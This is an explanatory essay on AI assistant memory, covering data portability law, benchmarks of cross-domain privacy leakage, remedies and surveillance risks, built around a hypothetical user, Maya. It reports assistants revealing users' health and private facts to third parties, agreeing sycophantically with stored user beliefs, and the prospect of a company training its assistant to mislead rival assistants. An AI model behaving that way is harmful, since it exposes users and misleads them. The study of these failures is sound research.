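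An import copies a large amount of data once, whereas assistants request particular items from a context record over time. The imported copy has no link to the original, so a correction made in ChatGPT does not reach Gemini. A summary can also leave something out without any sign of a gap. If ChatGPT described Maya's job and hobbies but omitted her lithium, Gemini would have no particular reason to ask about medicines.

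Importing can also bring together data that a person had kept apart. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Gemini now lets you import memory, chats from ChatGPT, Claude* that Gemini can use imported conversations alongside Gmail, Photos and Search if the user permits it. Maya might have chosen ChatGPT for questions about her health because Google already had her email.

An accurate memory can change meaning when it moves from one assistant to another. In *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, Frazier and Joseph (2025) imagine one assistant noting that a user likes emails to get to the point, and another recording this as the user ignoring email niceties. They suggest that the old assistant could answer thousands of questions from the new one, to pass on the context as well as the facts. But they also ask who would be liable for errors, and whether a company might train its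 assistant to teach rival assistants badly.

Context records would also pose a problem for Maya if she found a new job. Her work assistant has learned how she writes to clients, which would be useful there, but its memory also contains her current employer's confidential information.

### What the law lets a person take away

Companies offer import tools to win customers from each other. European law also gives people rights to take their data with them, whether or not a competitor wants it.

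Article 20 of the GDPR lets people receive, in a structured and machine-readable format, the personal data they have provided to a controller, and pass it to another controller. The first controller must send the data directly to the second if that is technically feasible. The right covers only data that the controller processes by automated means, based on the person's consent or a contract with them. It would cover most of what Maya types into her companion, but perhaps not what her work assistant holds, because employers often rely on other legal grounds.

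The right to data portability covers an assistant's memories only if the person "provided" them. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on portability, revised in 2017, include data that a company observes, such as heart rates from a fitness tracker, but exclude what the company infers from it. Under these guidelines, the right clearly covers Maya's statement "I take lithium" but not the inference that she "probably has a mood disorder".

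A stored memory that says "takes lithium" falls between these cases, because she supplied the fact but software chose and worded the entry. She should probably be able to take the entry with her, since rewording a fact does not turn it into an inference. By that reasoning, most of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues studied would qualify, because they came directly from what users had said.

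Companies gain less from the exclusion than it might seem, because Maya can take the conversations and another assistant can draw the same inferences from them. Oddly, the law lets her take everything she typed, which is the most revealing version of her data, but not a short profile that might serve her just as well. She can still use her right of access to see the inferences and copy them across by hand.

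Frazier and Joseph expect companies to argue that such insights are proprietary, and ask whether portability rules should cover patterns as well as raw data. There is a good case for covering patterns, because an inference about Maya is personal data however sophisticated the software that produced it. But easy transfer would also help mistakes such as "possibly manic" spread. A sensible rule would let her take inferences with their labels attached, and let a new assistant use one only after she confirms it.

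The Digital Markets Act goes further for the largest platforms. Under Article 6(9), a gatekeeper must give users, and any companies they authorise, free, continuous and real-time access to data that the users provide or generate through their activity on a core service. A portable record could therefore keep receiving Maya's Google searches as she makes them, whereas an Article 20 request usually produces a single copy. The phrase about activity most naturally describes searches and clicks, so it probably does not cover a profile inferred from them. The rule applies only to services that the Commission has designated, which leaves out many assistants.

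Both rights let data leave an assistant, but neither obliges the next one to read Maya's record. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, describe a similar limit in the Model Context Protocol. The protocol can carry only what services and AI applications choose to expose, and an application may withhold its conversation history and memory. They therefore call for a guarantee that AI applications can read users' data on major platforms with those users' authorisation.

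### Whether control by the user is enough

Heleen Janssen, Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh examined earlier personal data stores in *Personal information management systems: a user-centric privacy utopia?* (2020). They accepted that these systems can give people more insight into and control over their data, but argued that the systems do much less about what happens after a company receives the data, or about the imbalance of power and information between people and companies.

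The Stanford workshop's design is meant to rely on operations that the system can enforce and audit, not on recipients' good behaviour. This is possible only until the data is disclosed. Once the fitness company has read "takes lithium", only the law and the company's own conduct can stop it from keeping a copy. The workshop report leaves open how withdrawal of consent should spread through connected services.

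A portable record makes it easier for others to demand a person's data. An insurer that wanted Maya's history today would have to gather it from several companies, but with a portable record it could request the history through a single button on its application form. Her consent would often be invalid under the GDPR, but she would have to object while she still needed the insurance.

Some British employers used to make job applicants request their own police files and hand them over. Section 184 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to demand certain criminal and health records that people obtain through their right of access. A similar ban on demanding context records would help Maya more than another permission setting, because she could refuse without having to explain herself.

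Maya would also have to keep the record accurate, even if sensible defaults reduce the number of permissions she has to consider. If it had 200 entries and she confirmed each one twice a year, she would make 400 checks a year, more than one a day. She could check only the entries where a mistake would be dangerous, such as her medicines, and let others, such as her taste in music, go out of date.

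Frazier and Joseph warn that reviewing one's digital memory could become a new administrative chore. They imagine a user who tells an agent to forget their peanut allergy, forgets having done so, and months later asks it to order lunch. Maya would find this chore hardest during an episode, when an accurate record matters most.

Adoption has been slow partly because developers have little reason to support a store that few people use, and people have little reason to set up a store that few apps support. Talebirad and colleagues describe a similar problem for each user. Personal context makes an assistant more useful, but people may want to see that the assistant is useful before sharing any. They suggest that good results could persuade users to share more data over time. Their evidence so far is an account of one person's six months using a prototype built on files that the user owns.

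Proponents reply that language models have made these records more practical. Stanford HAI argues that people can now update their preferences by talking, and that agents working across many apps make a shared record more valuable. This is plausible, because older data stores mainly offered people control over their data, while an assistant that already has a record of Maya's night shifts can help her immediately. But the same models improve the memory features that companies build into their own products, which need almost no setup. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the platforms best placed to build rich records benefit most from keeping them closed.

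Easier switching is a more convincing benefit, because it does not depend on Maya managing her record well. Shah, South and colleagues argue in *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol* that a record owned by the user would make it easier to change provider and so increase competition. Frazier and Joseph compare this with telephone numbers, which customers used to lose when they changed carrier. If Maya could replace her companion in an afternoon, its provider would have a reason to treat her data well even if she never opened the log.

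Unlike a telephone number, which leaves the old carrier when it moves, a memory is copied. A transfer under Article 20 does not delete the original, so if Maya changes her companion three times, four companies may hold her diagnosis. A good switching tool would prompt her, after she had checked the new copy, to choose whether the old provider should erase its own.

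## How well assistants keep information where it belongs

The permissions described so far control which facts reach an assistant. Once Maya's companion holds her diagnosis, her job search and her sister's message, the model may be the only thing keeping them out of an email to her manager.

Cross-domain leakage occurs when information from one domain appears in, or wrongly influences, an answer in another. The assistant may state a fact outright, such as by mentioning Maya's lithium to her landlord. It may let the fact shape an answer without mentioning it, such as by steering her away from demanding jobs. It may also combine individually harmless facts into a sensitive one. Researchers use different tests for these failures, so a good result on one test is weak evidence about the other failures.

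### Stating a fact

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, with ten invented people. Each person has about 147 stored facts and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. For each task, the model receives all of the person's facts and an instruction to write a message to a particular recipient, such as a bank's loan officer. Labels mark which facts the task needs (about 7 on average) and which the message must not reveal (about 84).

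Suppose the task were to ask Maya's manager for fewer night shifts. Her rota would be necessary to share, and her sister's illness would be inappropriate. Her diagnosis would be debatable, because it might support the request. The researchers exclude debatable facts from the scores, so the two groups add up to fewer than 147.

Another model, DeepSeek-R1, reads each message and lists the facts it reveals. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the messages include. The violation rate is the share of facts that the tested model reveals at least once in a task where it should withhold them. The benchmark needs both scores because a model that wrote blank messages would have a violation rate of zero.

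| Model | Violation rate, five attempts per task | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-5's 25% is not the share of its messages that leaked something. An average fact was inappropriate in about 26 tasks, and the model attempted each task five times, so the fact had about 130 chances to leak. A uniform leak rate of only 0.2% per chance would produce the same result. In general, if a fact leaks with probability p in each message, the probability that it leaks at least once in n messages is

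1 − (1 − p)^n.

If Maya's companion had a 1% chance of mentioning her diagnosis in each email to work, it would have a 33% chance of mentioning it at least once in 40 emails.

Measured violations accumulated in the same way. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% when the researchers ran every task five times. The model revealed different facts in response to identical requests, so one discreet email gives Maya little assurance that the next 40 will be discreet too.

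Some of the leaked information plainly didn't belong in the message. A message to a financial aid office included the date of a change in blood-pressure medication, and one to a landlord mentioned a suspended nursing licence. Other leaks came from the right domain but were too detailed. When GPT-5 wrote to the financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14% of the unnecessary ones. Mireshghallah and colleagues call this a granularity failure. In Maya's case, a model might correctly decide that a message to her gym needs health information, then mention her diagnosis as well as her sore knee.

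Violations also rose steadily as the researchers added inappropriate facts to memory, while completeness stayed constant. A companion could therefore share more facts inappropriately the longer Maya uses it, even if the model never changes. The true violation rates are probably higher than those in the table, because DeepSeek-R1 counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it in full. A reference to "my psychiatrist" would not have counted as revealing bipolar disorder.

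### Shaping the answer

In CIMemories, the message goes to someone other than the user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when users ask questions for themselves and the assistant brings in unrelated memories. It tested 18 models on 200 such questions, each with a set of stored facts, ten on average. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence from those facts, and a question counted as a failure if any of three answers scored 3 or more. The median failure rate was 53%.

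The benchmark treats using a fact from another domain as correct, not as leakage, when the fact is relevant to the question, as Maya's lithium is to her diet. The researchers also added 100 questions that cannot be answered well without stored facts, to identify models that avoid leaks by ignoring memory altogether.

| Model | Inappropriate influence | Helpful facts missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|
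| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91% | 12% |

Across all 18 models, the two failure rates were only weakly related (a correlation of −0.38), so restraint does not have to make an assistant less useful. Maya would worry more about missed facts in a running plan and more about unwanted ones in a work email. The researchers sorted the 100 helpful cases by how many facts the answer needed, not by whether a fact came from another domain, so those results are only indirect evidence about cases like the lithium one.

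The researchers used a search program that repeatedly varied the memories and questions and favoured the versions that made models fail, so the median of 53% is not an estimate of how often assistants leak in ordinary conversations. When the researchers swapped the memories among the questions at random, failures became 2 to 12 times rarer. The comparison between models is more reliable, because six human annotators ranked eight models in nearly the same order as the judge (a correlation of about 0.9).

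Pulipaka and colleagues also tested whether stored beliefs make a model agree with the user when it should give an objective answer. The median failure rate was 98%, and even GPT-5.2 failed on 59% of these questions. Such agreement could harm Maya more than a disclosure would. If her companion had saved her remark that she no longer needs lithium, it might later treat that as a reason to support her stopping it.

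Stored preferences can spread in a similar way. Maya might like her companion to joke with her but not want jokes in a letter to the tax office. *BenchPreS*, which tests models on messages to third parties, found that models that follow preferences more faithfully also apply them more often where they don't belong.

All of these tests depend on a judge that reads the answer, so they miss influence that leaves no visible trace. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence by giving Claude Opus 4.6 routine writing tasks along with a random subset of 15 facts about one invented person from CIMemories. They trained a small model to predict from the answers whether a particular fact had been in memory. It predicted that the fact was present in 64% of cases where it was and in 32% of cases where it wasn't, a difference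 of 32 percentage points. For a judge that looked for the fact in the text, the difference was only 6 points.

The effect is real but modest. When the researchers made the trained model as cautious as the text-reading judge, it detected 14% of the facts that were present, compared with the judge's 8%. That rate is too low to diagnose Maya from one email. The trained model also detects a fact's influence whether or not the task called for that fact, so some of its advantage may come from detecting appropriate use. Still, the experiment shows that a stored fact can change an answer that passes a check for forbidden words.

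### Joining harmless facts

Suppose Maya has a calendar entry for "LC, Tuesday 9:30" and an email asking her to bring her LC card, and a hospital web page explains that LC stands for "lithium clinic". None of these would reveal much by itself. If she asks her companion to write to a colleague about swapping shifts, it might tell the colleague that she has an appointment at the lithium clinic on Tuesday.

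*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 invented cases. In each case, clues spread over four or five conversations together link a person to a sensitive service, a place and a date. Three models checked that no single conversation revealed the link. The researchers then gave the assistant an ordinary task that did not require the link, and counted the case as disclosed if at least two of three answers stated the link in full.

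They compared six memory systems, using the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write the answers. The systems disclosed the link in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, compared with 22.9% when the model received all the original conversations and zero when it received no history. LangMem had the lowest rate of the six, partly because of forgetting. It supplied the service, place and date together only 60% of the time.

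A further test showed that the connections between records matter as well as their contents. The researchers replaced shared names and identifiers with different labels in each passage but kept the service, place and date visible. In the 207 cases where this was possible, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. A filter that looks for sensitive words when the assistant saves a memory would miss the problem, because "LC" looks harmless at that point. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court likewise held in 1983 that no item of data is insignificant, because data that looks harmless alone can become revealing when linked to other data.

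The exact rates are less informative. Qwen3.5-9B completed no more than about a fifth of the tasks with any of the memory systems, so it does not represent a leading commercial assistant well. The researchers repeated the test on other models with up to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found rates from 0.7% to 20.1%. Models judged all the answers, and the researchers have not yet had people check them systematically.

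### How training can weaken restraint

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for a particular job by training it on further examples. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a model much less discreet. They wrote 3,000 office requests, each with two equally useful answers: one in which the assistant used whatever emails and files seemed relevant without asking, and one in which it asked for permission first. Every use of information in the examples was appropriate.

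The researchers fine-tuned six models on each version, then tested them on 493 unrelated scenarios in which they had to choose whether to share something. Models trained on the answers in which the assistant never asked lost an average of 70% of their original accuracy, while those trained on the cautious answers lost less than 1.5%. The first group seems to have learned a general habit of treating any information within reach as free to use.

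Ordinary training data had a smaller but substantial effect. Fine-tuning two models on conversations about emotional situations reduced their accuracy by 20% and 24%, and customer-support conversations reduced it by 17% and 19%. Computer code that printed its internal variables had a similar effect, while school mathematics had almost none.

Scores on a standard safety test changed by at most 2% after training on the emotional or customer-support conversations. A company that made Maya's companion warmer and then checked only whether it refused dangerous requests could therefore miss the damage. The 70% drop is an extreme case because the researchers designed the examples behind it to isolate the effect. On CIMemories, where models write messages instead of choosing an option, the average drop was 15%. The models were also fairly old, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1.

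The damage is partly avoidable. When Goel and colleagues removed the 10% of emotional conversations that weakened privacy most, GPT-4o mini's loss shrank from 24% to 15%. Training can also reduce privacy violations. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method that kept a small Qwen model's violation rate on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the original model.

### From invented people to Maya

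The people in these benchmarks are invented, which protects real patients but makes the tests simpler than real use. Each PersistBench question comes with 4 to 16 clearly stated facts in memory. The 65 ChatGPT users with stored memories in the study by Dash and colleagues had about 32 each, not counting any connected email or files. Since violations rose with the size of memory in CIMemories, tests with small memories may underestimate how often assistants share information they shouldn't.

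Other features of the tests push the results in the opposite direction. CIMemories and PersistBench put all of a person's facts into the model's input, whereas a product may retrieve only a few. Companies can also check answers before users see them. The benchmarks therefore measure how well the model itself withholds information more than how a complete product behaves.

People may also dispute the labels. CIMemories had GPT-5 label the facts while playing three types of person from well-known privacy surveys: one who distrusts organisations, one who weighs risks against benefits, and one who is unconcerned. It kept only the labels on which all three agreed. That removes many doubtful cases, but agreement between three roles played by one model is weaker evidence than agreement between three people. GPT-5 was also among the models tested, so its score depends partly on labels it produced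 itself.

Real preferences vary more than fixed labels allow. The disabled users whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether an assistant should remember everything or nothing. Maya might want to keep her diagnosis from her manager in March, then disclose it in June to get off night shifts, so a fixed label would be wrong in one of those months.

By late 2026, developers had released newer models than those in the main comparisons, but these may not be better at protecting personal information. GPT-5 had more violations than the older GPT-4o on CIMemories, while GPT-5.2 leaked less than GPT-4o on PersistBench. The benchmarks are better evidence that these failures exist, and that models differ widely, than of how often a current assistant would expose Maya's information.

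### Instructions and filters

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 instructions of different strengths. The strictest allowed only facts without which the task would be impossible. Stricter wording reduced violations, but it also reduced completeness, because the model wrote less overall. An email asking for different shifts might then omit both Maya's diagnosis and the dates she needs off.

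More precise instructions work better. Pulipaka and colleagues used software that read examples of failures and rewrote the instruction to prevent them. The new instruction told the model to distinguish between directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant memories, and not to treat the user's opinions as facts. It achieved a better balance than an instruction to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary.

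Forceful instructions can backfire. When Fairoze and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to protect a secret number, the model tended to avoid that number in unrelated answers, and the pattern of avoidance helped reveal it. A trained program guessed each digit correctly 5% of the time after a brief instruction and 64% after an emphatic one, compared with 10% by chance. The secrets were random numbers, so the same may not happen with a diagnosis.

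Another option is to check the answer after the model writes it. In MemJoin, a separate model was given a description of what the task permitted, and it removed forbidden details or blocked the answer. This reduced disclosure to between 0% and 0.3% in the two memory systems tested, and the share of completed tasks rose. The rise came mostly from tasks whose criteria included leaving out unrelated personal information, so it doesn't show that the answers became more useful in other ways. Someone also has to specify what is permitted, and a filter cannot easily remove the influence of information that the answer doesn't mention.

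### Memory divided by domain

An assistant usually reads its memories as one long list. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted the same memories under headings such as "health", "employment" and "finance", and tested seven models on PersistBench. Eleven fixed headings reduced leakage by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Letting the sorting model add its own headings, such as "family", reduced it by 8.8 points, and the models also missed slightly fewer helpful facts.

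This improvement is easy to make and does not appear to make the assistant less useful, but every memory still enters the model's input, whatever its domain, and leakage remained at about 47%. The headings help least when a memory belongs to several domains, such as Maya's remark that her night shifts are making her ill. They also do little to prevent leaks within a domain, such as disclosing a diagnosis along with a sore knee.

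Removing memories before the model reads them has a much larger effect, but usually at a price.

| Remedy | Tested by | Leakage or disclosure | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy instruction, with the MemGPT memory system | Yang and colleagues | 11.1% to 5.9% | Refusals rose from 10.0% to 18.8% |
| Masking personal details, with MemGPT | Yang and colleagues | 11.1% to 0% | Completed tasks fell from 18.1% to 7.0% |
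| Supplying only one record, with MemGPT | Yang and colleagues | 11.1% to 0% | Completed tasks fell from 18.1% to 16.0% |
| Headings by domain, with new ones allowed | Hannoon and colleagues | 56% to 47% | Missed helpful facts fell from 23% to 21% |
| Keeping only memories worded similarly to the question | Hannoon and colleagues | 56% to 24% | Missed helpful facts rose from 23% to 71% |
| A second model that selects memories | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50% to 31% | Missed helpful facts rose from 19% to 27% |

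The similarity method would be dangerous for Maya. A request for a summer running plan has little in common with the words "takes lithium", so the software might discard the one memory that matters. A second model is more likely to connect the two, but it can make the same mistakes as the model it protects.

### Rules applied before the model reads anything

Access rules can exclude a fact without relying on a model's judgement. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule based on who was present when the assistant recorded a fact. Those people are the fact's audience, A. Before each answer, software outside the model works out who will see it, using the membership of the conversation. If V is that set of viewers, the software admits the fact only if

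V ⊆ A,

which means that every current viewer already belonged to the fact's audience. If the software cannot tell who is present, it admits only public facts.

Suppose Maya tells her companion about her job search in private, so A contains only her. Later she uses the companion in a group chat with her colleague Tom. V now contains Maya and Tom, and because Tom is not in A, the job search never enters the model's input. When Maya is alone with the companion again, it can use both the job search and anything from the group chat.

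No forbidden fact reached the model's input in 79 invented scenarios, including some with unclear membership or false memories planted by others. Liu acknowledges that this result follows from the rule. The test is evidence that the software applied the rule correctly, but it doesn't show whether the rule suits real life.

Even so, this is a firmer guarantee than relying on the model to handle information properly. The model cannot state a fact it never receives, use it to shape an answer or combine it with other facts. Changing or fine-tuning the model makes no difference. In the earlier formula, p is zero, so the probability of a leak remains zero after any number of messages.

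However, the rule guarantees only that current viewers are allowed to see the information. If Maya asks her companion in private to draft an email to her manager, she is the only current viewer, so the rule as described would let the draft include her diagnosis. She could then send it without noticing the revealing sentence. To prevent this, the software would have to count the intended recipient as a viewer. The rule also doesn't keep irrelevant memories out of answers meant only for her. It would keep her sister's message out of a group chat, but the companion could still use the message when only Maya, or only the two sisters, are present, even when it is irrelevant.

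It also cannot stop the model from combining facts that are each permitted on their own. If Tom had been present when Maya mentioned her "LC" appointment, the companion could connect that with the public web page and tell him what "LC" meant.

The rule also blocks useful sharing. It treats another company's assistant like any other viewer, so the fitness assistant could not receive the lithium entry from a private conversation between Maya and her health assistant. Liu accepts this deliberately, because to decide who else could properly learn a fact, the software would have to interpret the fact and the situation, which would bring back the errors of judgement that the rule avoids.

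A rule based on purpose, like the permissions in a portable context record, would let Maya allow this flow. But she or the developer would have to think of it first, and they may not foresee a problem like the tremor after a run. A model that could read her whole record might connect the tremor to lithium, but the same access would let it mention lithium where it shouldn't.

The assistant may not know when to ask Maya about something the rule has blocked. In one part of Liu's system, a search returns "not found" whether an entry is missing or off limits, so the fitness assistant would have no sign that the lithium entry exists. When an assistant could endanger Maya by not knowing something, she therefore needs to grant permission in advance, or the assistant needs to ask about medicines every time.

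## The integrating assistant as a single point of surveillance

An access rule can stop an assistant from putting Maya's diagnosis in an email, but the diagnosis stays in the assistant's data store, where anyone with direct access can read it despite the rule. If Maya replaced her five assistants with one integrating assistant, a thief, a court or a jealous partner would need access to only one store to learn everything the five had stored about her.

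### What one view adds to several partial ones

Americans had this argument in the 1960s. Kraus (2013), in *Statistical Dèjá Vu*, traces it to a committee led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles. The committee reported in April 1965 that 20 federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punchcards and 30,000 computer tapes, and that researchers struggled to find out what existed. It recommended a national data center to preserve the files and make them available. Edgar Dunn, a consultant who reviewed the plan for the government, thought the statistical system's greatest deficiency was that it gave researchers no way to link records in one file with records in another.

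That ability also alarmed the public. The planners wanted the center only for research, but people feared secret government dossiers, and Congress held hearings. Representative Cornelius Gallagher introduced the House investigation in July 1966 by warning that "the computer neither forgives nor forgets" (quoted in The MIT Press Reader's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*). The government never built the center, and Kraus presents the Privacy Act of 1974 as the culmination of the outcry.

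The six facts about Maya make 15 possible pairs. Her health assistant holds one pair (her diagnosis and her lithium), and her companion holds another (her job search and her sister's illness). Only someone with access to more than one store can see the other 13, such as her night shifts and her spending.

A fuller file is also more convincing. Boing Boing's *Dangers of a giant national database* (2008) reproduces part of a 1967 article which predicted that as a computerised dossier grew, it would look more reliable and its users would be less likely to check it, however soft the data. Dates from Maya's rota and bank statement, for example, would make the false alarm about mania look well supported. And while the stores are separate, anyone who wants the whole picture has to approach five companies, each of which can refuse or ask why.

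The MIT Press Reader argues that people in the 1960s debate focused on protecting themselves from the state and paid too little attention to other dangers. With assistants, the obvious place to look for those dangers first is the company that holds the data.

### The provider

The provider of an integrating assistant needs no court order to use what Maya has told it. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, Meta says it can use people's interactions with Meta AI, including some through its smart glasses, to personalise content and advertisements across its services. When it chooses advertisements, according to the company, it leaves out conversations on some sensitive subjects, such as religion, health and politics.

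That exclusion is useful, but it covers only conversations about particular topics. If Maya chats about overtime, new furniture and what to buy at four in the morning, none of those conversations is about health. An advertising system could still learn that people with this pattern respond well to credit offers, and show her one at the start of a manic episode, without using any conversation about her illness. Nobody has shown that Meta's system does this, but the possibility is a reason to judge such promises by what the system can infer as well as by the topics it excludes.

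Axios reports that Meta, Google and OpenAI are exploring advertising in their chatbots. An advertisement inside an answer is harder to recognise than one beside a list of search results. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* describes a hypothetical woman whose assistant suggests boxing equipment that fits her monthly budget. She wonders whether the products are good or only advertised, can't remember letting the assistant see her budget, and buys them anyway because she is short of time. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the UK's ICO calls this development "AdTech 3.0" and says that companies must keep advertising transparent when they embed it in chatbot answers.

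Charging a subscription would not remove a company's incentive to collect personal data. Bogen points out in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that large language models are fairly interchangeable, so customers may leave when a competitor releases a better one. A company can discourage them from leaving by collecting personal data that makes its own assistant more useful. Maya might stay with a provider she distrusts because switching would mean explaining her illness again.

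### Courts and police

The largest test so far of what can happen to stored conversations came from a copyright dispute that did not involve most of the people who wrote them. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and in May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise delete. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) explains that the order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

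The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not its Enterprise and Edu plans, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still held some data from April to September 2025 in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* gives 9 October as the date of the order that released OpenAI from the duty to keep new chats.

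The newspaper also wanted to read conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion of them, and that the court eventually ordered OpenAI to give access to 20 million. Before giving access, OpenAI removed or masked identifying details, and it restricted copying. Anthropic had agreed to produce five million conversations in another case. OpenAI is a party to the dispute and describes its opponent in hostile terms, but it concedes that it lost on the 20 million.

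Masking protects a person less when one assistant handles her whole life. Software can remove Maya's name from a chat, but a colleague who read it would probably still recognise her if it mentioned her night shifts, lithium, job search and ill sister.

Governments are asking for the records of particular people more often. The following figures come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024, its successor for late 2025, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

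| Period | Requests for data other than content | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests to OpenAI for content rose about elevenfold in 18 months. In response, the company disclosed data from 17 accounts in the first period and 84 in the second. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users, so any one person's risk is very low. But the counts exclude civil lawsuits and conversations that police find on people's own phones.

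*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* review that found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years. In one, a teenager sued four social media companies over addiction and harm to his mental health. The companies' lawyers put his intimate conversations with ChatGPT on the public record, including one where he asked what his father had meant by a remark about money and happiness. Maya would run a similar risk in an American court if she sued her employer for damaging her mental health, because her claim would make evidence about her mental health relevant.

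An opponent in a lawsuit can demand the data from the user without involving the company. Katten explains that American civil procedure covers data in a person's "possession, custody, or control", and that a user who can log in and export a chat history probably controls it. The same reasoning would apply to a portable context record. If Maya kept her own record, she would limit what companies hold about her, but she would also become the obvious person for an opponent to demand it from.

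Providers sometimes go to the police themselves. OpenAI's software scans conversations for signs of danger, and human reviewers report a user if they see an imminent and credible risk to others. In May 2026, police in Florida arrested a man after OpenAI told the FBI about months of messages in which he had allegedly planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. The case is a strong argument for some monitoring, since there was a real woman to protect. But Maya might write something wild during an episode, and a reviewer who has never met her might mistake it for a plan.

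Some courts limit these demands. In September 2026, a federal judge in Nevada overturned an order requiring an expert witness to hand over his entire 40-page ChatGPT log. The National Law Review's *An Expert's AI History Is Not an Open Book* explains that he had to disclose the case summaries ChatGPT wrote for him, but not his prompts or drafts. OpenAI's (2026) guidance asks people bringing civil demands to specify a period and categories of records, and says the company may object if they have not first tried to get the data from their opponent. These limits matter more as a store of personal data grows, because an unrestricted demand to an integrating assistant would cover a person's health, money and family at once.

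### Employers, insurers and people at home

Employers have already used chatbot records against former staff. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a Michigan tyre salesman whose former employer sued him for soliciting its customers after he joined a rival. His lawyer volunteered a full search of his devices, which showed that he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover a deleted email. The company argued that he had tampered with evidence, and the judge awarded it some of its legal fees. The salesman's conduct was the main problem, but the search also exposed everything else he had asked ChatGPT.

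An employer that supplies the assistant may not need a lawsuit to obtain its records. On ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, for example, the customer's administrators decide how long to keep conversations. If Maya used her work account as her integrating assistant because it was the best one she had, her employer would control the storage settings for the conversations that included her diagnosis.

There is no well-documented case of an insurer setting a price from an assistant's memory, but General Motors' sale of driving data shows that insurers will use such records when somebody offers them. Bogen raises the less obvious possibility that a person's own agent could negotiate with life insurance companies on her behalf. An agent with access to all of her pooled data would then be answering the insurer's questions, so the insurer would not need direct access. The leakage tests described earlier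 give little reason to assume that the agent would withhold the right information.

Privacy International asks whether others, including family members, might gain access to an assistant's data, though it cites no cases. An abusive partner who knew Maya's passcode or had set up her phone could ask an integrating assistant whether she was planning to leave, and the answer could draw on her messages, bank account and calendar. Without the assistant, he would have to search five separate apps and interpret what he found himself.

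Security against strangers and companies does little to stop someone who can unlock the phone. The assistant would protect Maya better if it required a separate code before answering from sensitive domains and kept a log of the questions asked, which she could read on another device.

Relatives can also gain access without ill will. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on an OECD website, notes that grieving families have read a dead relative's AI conversations to understand that person better, and that the law on access after death or incapacity is inconsistent or absent. If Maya became too ill to decide for herself, she might want her sister to see her sleep record but not her conversations about her sister.

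### Intruders, and a calculation

Privacy International observes that every app a person connects makes the assistant a more valuable target and gives attackers another way in. But a company that keeps everything in one data store has only one to guard. A calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice between one store and several depends on.

Suppose that each of five separate stores has a 1% chance of exposure each year, independently of the others, and that a single pool holding all five domains also has a 1% chance. Let K be the number of domains exposed in a year. The average is the same in both cases:

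- five stores: 5 × 0.01 = 0.05
- one pool: 0.01 × 5 = 0.05

The chance that all five stores fail in the same year is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, while the pool has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing everything. The chance that at least one store fails is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, so small leaks from the five stores are about five times as common as a total leak from the pool.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how harm grows. One plausible assumption is that it grows with K². Since K² = K + K(K − 1), this counts each exposed domain once and each pair of exposed domains twice, which gives weight to what someone can learn by joining them. For five stores, the average of K² is its variance plus the square of its mean:

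5 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.05² = 0.0495 + 0.0025 = 0.052.

The pool's expected yearly harm is 0.01 × 5² = 0.25. To do no more harm than the five stores, the pool would need a yearly risk of 0.052 ÷ 25, or about 0.21%, which is about a fifth of the risk for each store.

Other assumptions give other answers.

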